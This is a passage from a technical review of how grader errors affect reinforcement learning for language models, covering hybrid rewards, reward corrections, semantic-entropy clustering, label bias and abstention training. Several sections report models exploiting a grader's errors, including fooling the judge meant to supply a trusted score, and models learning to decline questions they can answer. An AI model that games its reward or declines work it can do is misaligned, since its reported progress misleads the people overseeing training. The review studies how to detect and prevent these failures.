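Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined a rule checker with a reward model in a method called HERO. They first measured the error rates of both kinds of grader on 750 responses to mathematics problems with awkward answers:

| Grader | False rejections | False acceptances | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule from the verl training library | 89.9% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
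| Math-Verify as used in verl | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Math-Verify called directly | 61.4% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, lenient cutoff | 8.3% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, strict cutoff | 37.6% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in the test with artificial errors. On real wrong answers from language models, it accepted at least nine times that share at every cutoff here. Error rates measured on artificial mistakes can therefore make a grader look much safer than it is, though the two tests also used different problems and cutoffs.

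HERO lets the rule decide which of two ranges a reward falls in, and the reward model decides where in that range. If *x* is the response's reward-model score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 among responses with the same rule verdict, the reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha x & \text{if the rule rejects the response} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta x & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

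With *α* and *β* at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a persuasive wrong answer that the rule rejects can't get a higher reward than an answer it accepts. If the rule rejects the whole group, the model can still learn from the reward model's ranking. HERO also gives more weight to questions where the reward model's scores vary widely.

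Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems that were easy to check and, separately, on 2,000 that were hard to check:

| Reward | Easy training: easy tests | Easy training: hard tests | Hard training: easy tests | Hard training: hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Rule only | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
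| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

HERO scored highest in every column. Its biggest lead, 9.2 points over the rule alone, was on hard-to-check tests after training on easy-to-check problems. GPT-4o graded those tests, so some of that lead could reflect the judge's preferences. With a second base model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO led the better of the other two rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

The easy-to-check problems were also better for training the Qwen model, even when it was graded on the hard-to-check tests. This supports choosing or rewriting problems so that a rule can grade them. But OctoThinker did slightly better on the hard-to-check tests after HERO training on hard-to-check problems, so the pattern may depend on the model.

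### Correcting for known error rates

Another option is to leave the grader alone and correct the rewards for its known error rates. The simplest correction uses the same algebra as the corrected benchmark score:

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{reward} - a}{J}$$

With the MATH-500 judge, the reward becomes 1.32 for an accepted answer and −0.67 for a rejected one. A correct answer still gets a negative reward 16.2% of the time, but the average reward is exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

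Under GRPO, correcting the rewards this way has no effect, because the advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. The correction has to come after the program computes the advantages. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also adjusts for how errors change the spread of the rewards. It reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tried two corrections. One needs both error rates and becomes unstable as *J* approaches zero. The other needs only the false-rejection rate, which they estimated during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier. When they made the grader reject certain answer formats, the second correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

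Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If errors multiply every update by *J*, shrinking it, dividing by *J* restores its size. But this can't fix an update that points in the wrong direction. Zhu and Kang found that the second correction failed on wrong references that matched the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an error that the model can exploit.

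*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when training with a fixed grader increases the reward while reducing correctness. It also proposes a correction that uses audits, in which someone labels some of the responses as truly correct or incorrect. An audit can show that a common kind of accepted answer is wrong, which the two error rates alone can't show. But the correction requires reliable labels throughout training.

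### Does the kind of error matter more than its rate?

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. This explains most of the results above. Randomly flipping 40% of rewards lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than four points, while rewarding a single keyword that few responses contained at first destroyed a model's ability to add.

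The error rate still matters when the kind of error stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. A developer who knows only that a judge is 75% accurate has good reason to avoid it. A score of 95% is less conclusive, because it doesn't show whether the model can learn to trigger the remaining errors.

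Wrong verdicts can also do harm that the training benchmark doesn't measure. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after mathematics training with uncorrected verdict errors.

The evidence comes from a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one possibility is the contamination mentioned earlier. The Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

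If a model can improve with random rewards, its improvement under a faulty grader doesn't show that the grader's errors are harmless. This weakens the case for tolerance more than the case for caution, because much of the evidence for tolerance comes from Qwen models that did well despite the noise. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, for example, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more noise than it took to make Llama-3.1-8B collapse.

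Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. For free-form answers, that means having people or a stronger judge regrade a sample of responses from several points in the run. The clearest sign that the model has learned to exploit the grader is that the reward rises while the trusted score stays flat or falls. The trusted grader must also be hard to fool. In one study they cite, the trained model's responses fooled the judge meant to provide the trusted score.

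## Whether uncertainty scores measure the model or the comparison method

Semantic entropy depends on equivalence decisions twice. A program first groups the sampled answers, and a mistake at this step changes the score. A grader also labels answers so that researchers can test the score, and a mistake there changes only how accurate the score appears.

### Splitting and merging

A grouping program can split answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that don't. Here is what each error does to the semantic entropy of ten samples:

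| Ten samples | Entropy with correct groups | Error | Entropy after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" in two wordings, five of each | 0 | Splits the wordings | 0.693 |
| Five "Paris", five "Madrid" | 0.693 | Merges the cities | 0 |

After both errors, the model that always answers Paris appears to be guessing, and the model that is guessing appears certain.

AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so an error that raised every question's entropy by the same amount would not change it. But splitting errors affect some questions more than others, because they are more likely when a model varies its wording, which it can do even for a fact it has learned well. In the earlier example of the television service, semantic entropy wrongly indicated that the model was uncertain, and Farquhar and colleagues note that entropy computed without clustering gave the right prediction.

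### Testing the comparison tools

Hoche and colleagues argue that the comparison step is the weak point. To support this, they tested the tools usually borrowed for that step on pairs of answers whose relation they already knew. For example, they had a language model change only the key fact in correct answers, so that Alfred Wallace replaced Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*.

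The table shows the average similarity for three kinds of pairs. The entailment model's figures are probabilities and the encoders' are cosine similarities, so they can be compared within a column but not across a row.

| Pair | Same answer? | Entailment model | Sentence encoder | Same encoder after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | 0.29 | not reported | 0.80 |
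| Full sentence and bare reference | Yes | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and the same answer with the fact changed | No | not reported | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The untrained sentence encoder gives contradictory answers a much higher similarity than equivalent ones because it responds mainly to topic and wording, which the contradictory answers share. The graded model's internal activations have a similar weakness. When pairs of right and wrong answers ended in the same four words, their activations had an average similarity of 0.87.

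The entailment model's 0.29 partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as the same answer. In one pair, the short answer names Darwin and the long one adds that he published the book in 1859. The long answer doesn't follow from the short one, so a strict two-way test should separate them. Hoche and colleagues count separating them as a mistake because the question asked only for the author. The 0.27 is harder to defend, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer to the question.

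### Training a replacement

To build a better comparison tool, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model judged each answer against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions that had at least two correct answers and one wrong one, and trained the encoder on groups of three: a correct answer *a*, another correct answer *b* and a wrong answer *w*. If *s* is the similarity between two answers, the loss for each group is

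$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,w) - s(a,b) + 0.2\bigr)$$

If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.70 and the wrong one is at 0.65, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the wrong answer away. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero. The encoder reads each answer together with the question, and because the wrong answer replies to the same question, topic alone can't separate it from the correct ones. Using wrong answers from other questions gave a final AUROC of 0.705 instead of 0.759.

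The method needs no labels for whether two samples match, but it needs a judge to match each sample to a reference. It also assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. For the question about when the Golden State Warriors won the championship, that assumption would teach the encoder that "2015" and "2022" mean the same thing.

The researchers put the trained encoder into existing uncertainty scores and tested them on six models and six datasets. Three of the datasets contain questions about images. Each model answered either those three or the other three, which made 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

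| Score | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, counting version | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel language entropy, better version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Entropy of a cosine-similarity matrix | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Token entropy, from a single answer | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The new encoder improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons across seven scores, counting variants. Three of the six losses were for token entropy on HotpotQA, and the other three were for kernel scores on a set of deliberately difficult image questions. The encoder was also about 30 times faster than the entailment model because it processes each answer once instead of processing each pair of answers.

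These 126 comparisons are not independent, since the seven scores used the same questions and correctness labels. But the average gains are large, and on some datasets the original scores barely worked. On TriviaQA with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.458, which is worse than chance. The trained encoder raised it to 0.843.

The aggregation step matters too. With the entailment model, switching from semantic entropy to the better kernel score raises the AUROC by 0.072, more than half the gain from replacing the comparison tool. The result also depends on the cutoff for treating two answers as the same, which Hoche and colleagues set at 0.5 in their main tests. For the counting version, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.656, and raising it to 0.7 increased the AUROC to 0.751. A lower cutoff merges more answers, so in these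 tests wrongly merging answers seems to have hurt the AUROC more than wrongly separating them.

### Why an earlier study found little difference

According to Hoche and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues found that switching between ready-made comparison tools brought only limited improvements. Hoche and colleagues argue that switching couldn't help much because none of the tools suited the task.

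The two studies also compared different kinds of answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which leaves less room for the differences in length that entailment models handle poorly. Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length or form. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to compare answers, because it agreed well with human raters, whereas Hoche and colleagues tested a smaller entailment model and sentence encoders. The results from Hoche and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against using those tools on answers of uneven length, but they don't show that a prompted model judge would do badly.

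### Clusters checked by hand

A more direct test compares a program's clusters with a person's. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses this test on 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows how often each method agreed with that person about whether two answers meant the same thing.

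| Method | All answers mean the same | Answers differ in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 84% |
| Two-way entailment, judged by DeBERTa | 89% | 85% |
| Sentence vectors, strict distance limit | 77% | 82% |
| Sentence vectors, loose distance limit | 76% | 66% |

Apart from the loose distance limit, the methods perform similarly, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' finding. But none of them is especially accurate. When all the answers meant the same thing, GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated a fifth of the pairs. A split into clusters of 89 and 11 would produce about that many errors and give an entropy of 0.35 instead of the correct value, 0.

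This was a small test in which one person sorted answers from one model. The questions could be answered in one or a few words, so it provides little evidence about the long and short answers in Hoche and colleagues' tests.

### Ten samples are too few

Even perfect clusters give the wrong entropy if there are too few samples. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Madrid" 10% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.325. In about 35% of sets of ten samples, "Madrid" never appears and the measured entropy is 0. Averaged over all possible sets, the measured entropy is 0.267, which is 18% too low.

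McCabe and colleagues found the same bias in real models. They treated the entropy of 100 samples as the true value and measured how far the entropy of ten samples was from it. Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If *n* samples fall into *k* clusters and *f*₁ of those clusters contain a single answer, an estimate of the total number of meanings is

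$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For clusters of five, three, one and one, this gives 4 × 10 / 8 = 5, which suggests that the model can produce one more distinct answer than it has so far. The formula divides by zero when all the answers differ, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and use the result to adjust the entropy. This reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

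The correction could make splitting errors worse. If a model gives the same answer ten times and the program wrongly puts each of three answers in its own cluster, the formula estimates 4 × 10 / 7, or 5.7 meanings, when there is only one. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that splitting errors can push the entropy up while small samples push it down. The two biases may roughly cancel in an average over many questions and still leave the estimates for individual questions badly wrong.

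McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods for detecting wrong answers. The corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, and ordinary semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh. Their estimate of the number of meanings did slightly better than the corrected entropy, and so, more surprisingly, did predictive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. Clustering by meaning therefore doesn't always improve a score, though Farquhar and colleagues had found a clear advantage for it. Imperfect clusters may be one reason for the weaker result.

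### When the correctness labels are wrong

All these AUROC values also depend on a grader's verdicts. Random grading errors make every score look weaker but, on average, leave the scores in the same order. Let *A* be the true AUROC, *u* the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *v* the share of rejected answers that are wrong. A derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

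$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (u + v - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If *u* is 0.95 and *v* is 0.80, two scores with true AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.69 appear to have AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.64, so the better score still ranks higher.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for a grader that reverses each verdict with probability *p*, in which the multiplier is 1 − 2*p*. The two formulas agree when half of the answers are correct. When a model is right 90% of the time and the grader reverses 10% of its verdicts, half of the rejected answers are actually correct. The multiplier is then 0.49, not the 0.80 that the simpler formula gives, and a true AUROC of 0.79 is measured as 0.64. The same random error rate therefore lowers the measured AUROC more when the tested model is very accurate.

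### When the grader and the score share a bias

Grading errors that depend on a property of the answer, such as its length, can make a useless uncertainty score look good. Suppose there are two correct answers, one short and one long, and two wrong answers, also one short and one long. If the uncertainty score depends only on length and is higher for longer answers, its true AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half. If the grader wrongly rejects the long correct answer, the only accepted answer is short and two of the three rejected answers are long, so the measured AUROC rises to (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83.

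Comparison methods and uncertainty scores both often penalize longer answers. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "It's Paris" has a token F1 of 0.67, but "The capital of France is Paris" has only 0.33 after removing the article, so a cutoff of 0.5 rejects it. Some uncertainty scores penalize length because a longer answer has a lower total probability, even when each of its tokens is as probable as those in a shorter answer.

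Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders. Counting an answer's words or characters did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the grader used word overlap or sentence vectors, but it came last when the grader was a model judge. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using model judges to test uncertainty scores, after checking the judges against people on each new task.

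Length is only one bias that a score and a grader might share. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both lower an answer's probability and make a word-overlap grader reject it. They also warn against using the same language model to compute the score and to judge the answers. A bias can also make a score look worse than it is, if the grader tends to reject the answers that the score rates as most certain.

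Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much a researcher could gain by choosing a convenient grader. For each score, they counted how often it was among the top three, first using an average over several model judges and then using whichever grader favoured it most:

| Score | Average of judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
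| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |

Answer length ranked in the top three almost a third of the time even with the averaged judges. That could be a remaining bias, but length may also be a real clue, for example if a model writes more when it is unsure.

Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could be as high as 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. They also recommend tasks that a program can grade exactly, such as writing code that must pass tests.

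Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, which may be a weakness in Hoche and colleagues' results. They trained their encoder on a Qwen judge's verdicts and took the test labels from a Llama judge. Suppose both judges wrongly reject some kind of correct answer. The encoder would learn to separate those answers from other correct ones, which would raise the entropy on the same questions where the test labels are wrong. The score would then look better than it is. They used different judges to avoid this dependency, but nine leading judges in a study mentioned earlier made very similar errors. Human labels for a sample of the test answers would help settle this.

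### Calibration depends on the grouping

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. Calibration measures whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident.

For free-form answers, this has no meaning until someone decides which answers count as the same. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, build that decision into the definition. A function *B* assigns each answer to a group. The model's confidence is the share of its answers in the largest group, and the model is right if the reference falls in that group too. If *c* is the confidence and *h* is 1 when the model is right and 0 otherwise, the model is calibrated relative to *B* if

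$$\mathbb{E}[h - c \mid c] = 0$$

Suppose the reference for Einstein's birth is "14 March 1879", and a model answers "1879" four times, "14 March 1879" three times and "1878" three times:

| What *B* keeps | Largest group | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year | 1879, in seven answers | 70% | Yes |
| The whole answer | "1879", in four answers | 40% | No |

Changing how answers are grouped changes both the model's measured confidence and whether its answer is judged correct, even though the answers themselves stay the same. A model can therefore be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

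Good calibration doesn't show that the grouping is sensible, either. If *B* put every answer in one group, the model would always be 100% confident and always right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

Nakkiran and colleagues used a strong language model as *B* to reduce each answer to a short standard form. This avoids the inconsistent matches described earlier, because each answer goes into exactly one group. With this grouping, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when a model reasoned step by step before answering.

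Their explanation starts from how base models learn. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%, it could predict its training text better by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most likely answer. Training should make such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Models often can't tell this before working through a problem. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any *B*, a model is calibrated relative to *B* exactly when no improvement of this kind is left. Their claim that ordinary training makes these improvements is still partly a conjecture, although the experiments support it.

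These results are good evidence that uncertainty scores can measure something about the model, because the same kind of grouping gave good calibration for base models and poor calibration for many other models. Some of the difference could still come from *B* if it makes more mistakes on the longer answers that follow step-by-step reasoning.

### What perfect clusters would still miss

A comparison tool should group wrong answers as reliably as right ones. Hoche and colleagues' encoder gave a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France, and 0.980 to two wrongly naming Madrid.

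Even with such a tool, semantic entropy can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and this puts a ceiling on what the score can achieve. Suppose the clusters are perfect, every question the model gets right has an entropy of 0, and a share *c* of its wrong answers are just as consistent. A right answer then ties with a wrong one with probability *c* and otherwise scores lower, so

$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - c) + \frac{c}{2} = 1 - \frac{c}{2}$$

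If 40% of the wrong answers are fully consistent, the AUROC can't exceed 0.80, however good the comparison tool is. Real scores will usually be lower, because models are also inconsistent on some questions they answer correctly.

Varied answers can also be correct. A model asked to name a continent could give each of the seven equally often and reach an entropy of 1.95 without making a mistake. A developer can avoid this by asking questions with only one right answer.

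Consistent errors are harder to deal with. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question or posing counterfactual scenarios, which might expose an answer that depends on the wording. But if the model learned the same false fact from many sources, it may repeat it however the question is phrased. A system that declines to answer only when entropy is high would then give the user the false answer.

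## How wrong verdicts change when a model learns to abstain

Uncertainty scores affect which answers a user sees but don't change the model. Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know", usually by rewarding an abstention more than a wrong answer and less than a right one. Rejecting a correct answer during this training makes abstaining look better than it is, and accepting a wrong answer makes guessing look better than it is.

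### A reward with three values

If training gives wrong answers and abstentions the same reward, guessing never lowers a model's reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average. Answering therefore earns more than abstaining when *q* is above one half, as *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

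Here are the GRPO advantages for the five Einstein replies under this reward, with the same three graders as before:

| Reply | Careful grader | Exact match | Lax grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1879. | +0.75 | +1.75 | +0.50 |
| Eighteen seventy-nine. | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.50 |
| 14 March 1879. | +0.75 | −0.75 | +0.50 |
| He was born in 1878. | −1.75 | −0.75 | +0.50 |
| I don't know. | −0.50 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

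An abstention has a positive advantage whenever the grader rejects more of the group's answers than it accepts. Exact match does this here even though the model usually gets the question right, so training with it encourages "I don't know", while training with the careful grader discourages it.

Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, strengthens this effect. To encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones, it adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that the grader accepts. In the Einstein example, the advantage of "I don't know" becomes −1.00 with the careful grader and +1.00 with exact match, which is twice the difference without TIAR.

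### How grading errors move the threshold

A short calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, gives the size of the shift. A grader with a false-acceptance rate of *a* accepts an answer with probability *a* + *Jq*, where *J* is again one minus the two error rates. Answering then earns 2(*a* + *Jq*) − 1 on average, so it pays when

$$q > \frac{0.5 - a}{J}$$

| Grader | False acceptances | False rejections | Answering pays above |
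|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Strict rule | 0% | 40% | 0.83 |
| Model judge from the MATH-500 test | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.33 |

With the strict rule, a model that is right 80% of the time gets more reward by abstaining. With the judge, a model can get more reward by guessing even if almost two-thirds of its guesses are wrong. A 40% false-rejection rate is realistic, since containment match rejected at least 39% of Llama-3.1-70B's correct answers on HotpotQA. If a rule rejects more than half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the threshold for answering is above 1, so a model gets more reward by abstaining even when it is certain.

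These are averages, and a rule's errors usually cluster on certain questions. If the reference is "Poland" and the model always writes "the early Polish state", the rule rejects every answer to that question. The model may then learn to abstain on questions whose answers are hard to match rather than on those it lacks the knowledge to answer. It could instead learn to write "Poland", much as Egashira and colleagues' models learned to avoid false rejections, but only if it tries that wording before it stops answering.

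Real models follow the threshold only loosely. *Honesty Is a Race* tested a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics with a penalty of *λ* for wrong answers. Answering gives a positive average reward if the checker accepts more than *λ*/(1 + *λ*) of the answers. The checker accepted 70.1% before training, so the model should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. In one run with a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering, perhaps because it improved during training. Two runs with a penalty of about 8.9 ended in abstention. If the checker had falsely rejected 40% of the correct answers, it would have accepted only 42%, and the penalty limit would have fallen from 2.3 to 0.7. Even TruthRL's penalty of 1 would then favour never answering.

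*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found an even weaker link. It trained models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should move the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. Yet the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But Wei, Yang and colleagues saw abstentions rise from 15.4% to 33.7% over the same range of rewards. The formula therefore shows whether a grading error will make a model abstain more or less often, but it is a poor guide to the size of the change.

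### TruthRL with a judge and with a rule

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, each with up to 50 retrieved web pages. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Two-valued reward, model judge | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
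| Three-valued reward, model judge | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |
| Three-valued reward, rule checker | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% | −3.6 |

For the rule checker, the paper reports only the truthfulness score and the percentage of wrong answers, but the other two figures can be calculated from these. They show that the model had almost stopped answering and that practically none of its remaining answers were correct.

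Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge did better because it recognized partial correctness. However, their judge's prompt allows only a score of 0 or 1, so it more likely did better because it rejected fewer correct answers. For example, the reference answer to a question about how often the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year is a full sentence saying that she has been nominated twice but has never won. The judge accepted the answer "0", which a simple string comparison would reject. The good result with the judge also doesn't seem to depend on which model did the final grading, because three judges gave truthfulness scores between 35.6 and 39.7.

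The table's comparison is hard to interpret because Wei, Yang and colleagues call the rule "simple" but don't describe it or report its error rates. It is therefore unclear how many false rejections it takes to make a model stop answering, or whether better normalization and a list of aliases would have prevented this. The comparison also covers only one model and one training set.

It is also odd that the model gave no correct answers. If the rule had only raised the threshold, the model should have kept answering questions that have short, standard answers such as "New York", which almost any rule can match. The result looks more like a general collapse into abstention, which can happen even when every verdict is right.

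### Abstention collapse with correct verdicts

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small Qwen model on a mix of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, with a program as the grader. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

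In a control experiment without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. So the penalties on hard questions had taught the model to abstain on easy ones too. This can happen because the same weights influence whether the model answers each question.

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this may not rescue a model that has almost stopped answering. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the pull of the reward and the pull back towards the starting model are both multiplied by *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 to about 0.001 when *s* is 0.001, so both pulls become about 250 times weaker and the model gets stuck. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because a model that never answers is never penalised for a wrong answer, so the training curve looks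 like progress. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did start answering again, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse with the three-valued reward and a 70-billion-parameter judge. With a batch size of 64, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. Early in training, all the other responses were wrong in many of the groups with abstentions, so abstaining had a positive advantage. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and GRPO provides no training signal from that group.

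A bad grader can help cause a collapse, although a collapse alone doesn't prove that the grader is bad. Che and colleagues show that the kind of collapse they study happens only if answering every question would earn a negative average reward. Before training, TruthRL's model answered 48.8% of CRAG's test questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, for an average reward of +0.053. A grader that falsely rejected only 6% of the correct answers would have made this average negative. A strict rule could easily have rejected that many, although Wei, Yang and colleagues' experiment can't show that it did.

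A developer can investigate the cause by forcing the model to answer the questions it declines, then having both people and the training grader grade the answers. If the grader rejects answers that people judge correct, it is at least part of the problem. If it accepts them, the collapse probably came from the training process.

### Labels made before training

Other methods set in advance which questions a model should decline. For their R-Tuning baseline, Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was judged correct, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" and trained the model to write that.

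This procedure is very sensitive to false acceptances, because a single one is enough to mark an unknown question as known. If each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

$$1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$$

About 92% of unknown questions would then keep their reference answers, and the model would learn to state facts it doesn't know. Keeping this share below 5% would require a false-acceptance rate of about one in 5,000.

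Random false rejections have the opposite pattern. The table shows how often each kind of error produces a wrong label, assuming that the model always answers the known question correctly:

| Samples per question | Unknown question marked as known, with 1% false acceptances | Known question marked as unknown, with 40% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40% |
| 8 | 8% | 0.07% |
| 256 | 92% | Almost never |

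Real errors are seldom independent. If a model's 256 wrong answers are five different answers repeated many times, and the judge always treats identical answers alike, the judge has only five chances to accept a wrong answer. The share of wrong labels then falls from 92% to about 5%. But repetition makes false rejections worse. If the checker has no alias for "the early Polish state" and the model always uses that wording, the checker rejects all 256 answers, and training teaches the model to decline a question it can answer.

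The version of R-Tuning in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* always trains the model to write the reference answer and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If the grader wrongly rejected a correct answer, the model would learn to write the reference answer, "Poland", and add that it is unsure. It would learn the accepted wording but also learn to doubt a fact it already knew.

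Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, replaces fixed labels with a check during training, because a model's knowledge can change as it trains. If the judge accepts at least one answer in a group, every abstention in that group gets a reward of −1. Otherwise, each gets +1. A single false acceptance can therefore change the reward for every abstention in a group from +1 to −1.

### Rewarding confidence by cluster size

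An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, base the decision on agreement among the model's answers. Their method, FISCORE, works like this:

1. The model writes ten short answers to a question and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each.
2. DeBERTa, the entailment model from the first semantic entropy paper, sorts the answers into semantic clusters.
3. An answer in a cluster of five or more earns a confidence reward if the model wrote "sure".
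4. An answer in a smaller cluster earns the reward if the model wrote "unsure".

An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention. FISCORE rewards each answer separately, so it can encourage a model to be confident in a common answer to a question and to doubt a rare answer to the same question.

Because of the cutoff, a splitting error can change the reward for every answer in the split cluster. Suppose a model answers "the FBI" four times, "Federal Bureau of Investigation" four times and "the CIA" twice. Eight of the ten answers agree, so those eight should earn the reward for "sure". If the entailment model fails to match the abbreviation with the full name, it produces two clusters of four, and all eight answers earn the reward for "unsure".

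An and Xu also reward answers that match the reference, to stop the model from agreeing with itself on a wrong answer. This accuracy reward can't correct the split, because it is the same whether the model writes "sure" or "unsure". Merging errors cause the opposite problem. If the program puts four answers of "1879" and one of "1878" in the same cluster, it also rewards the model for being sure of the wrong year.

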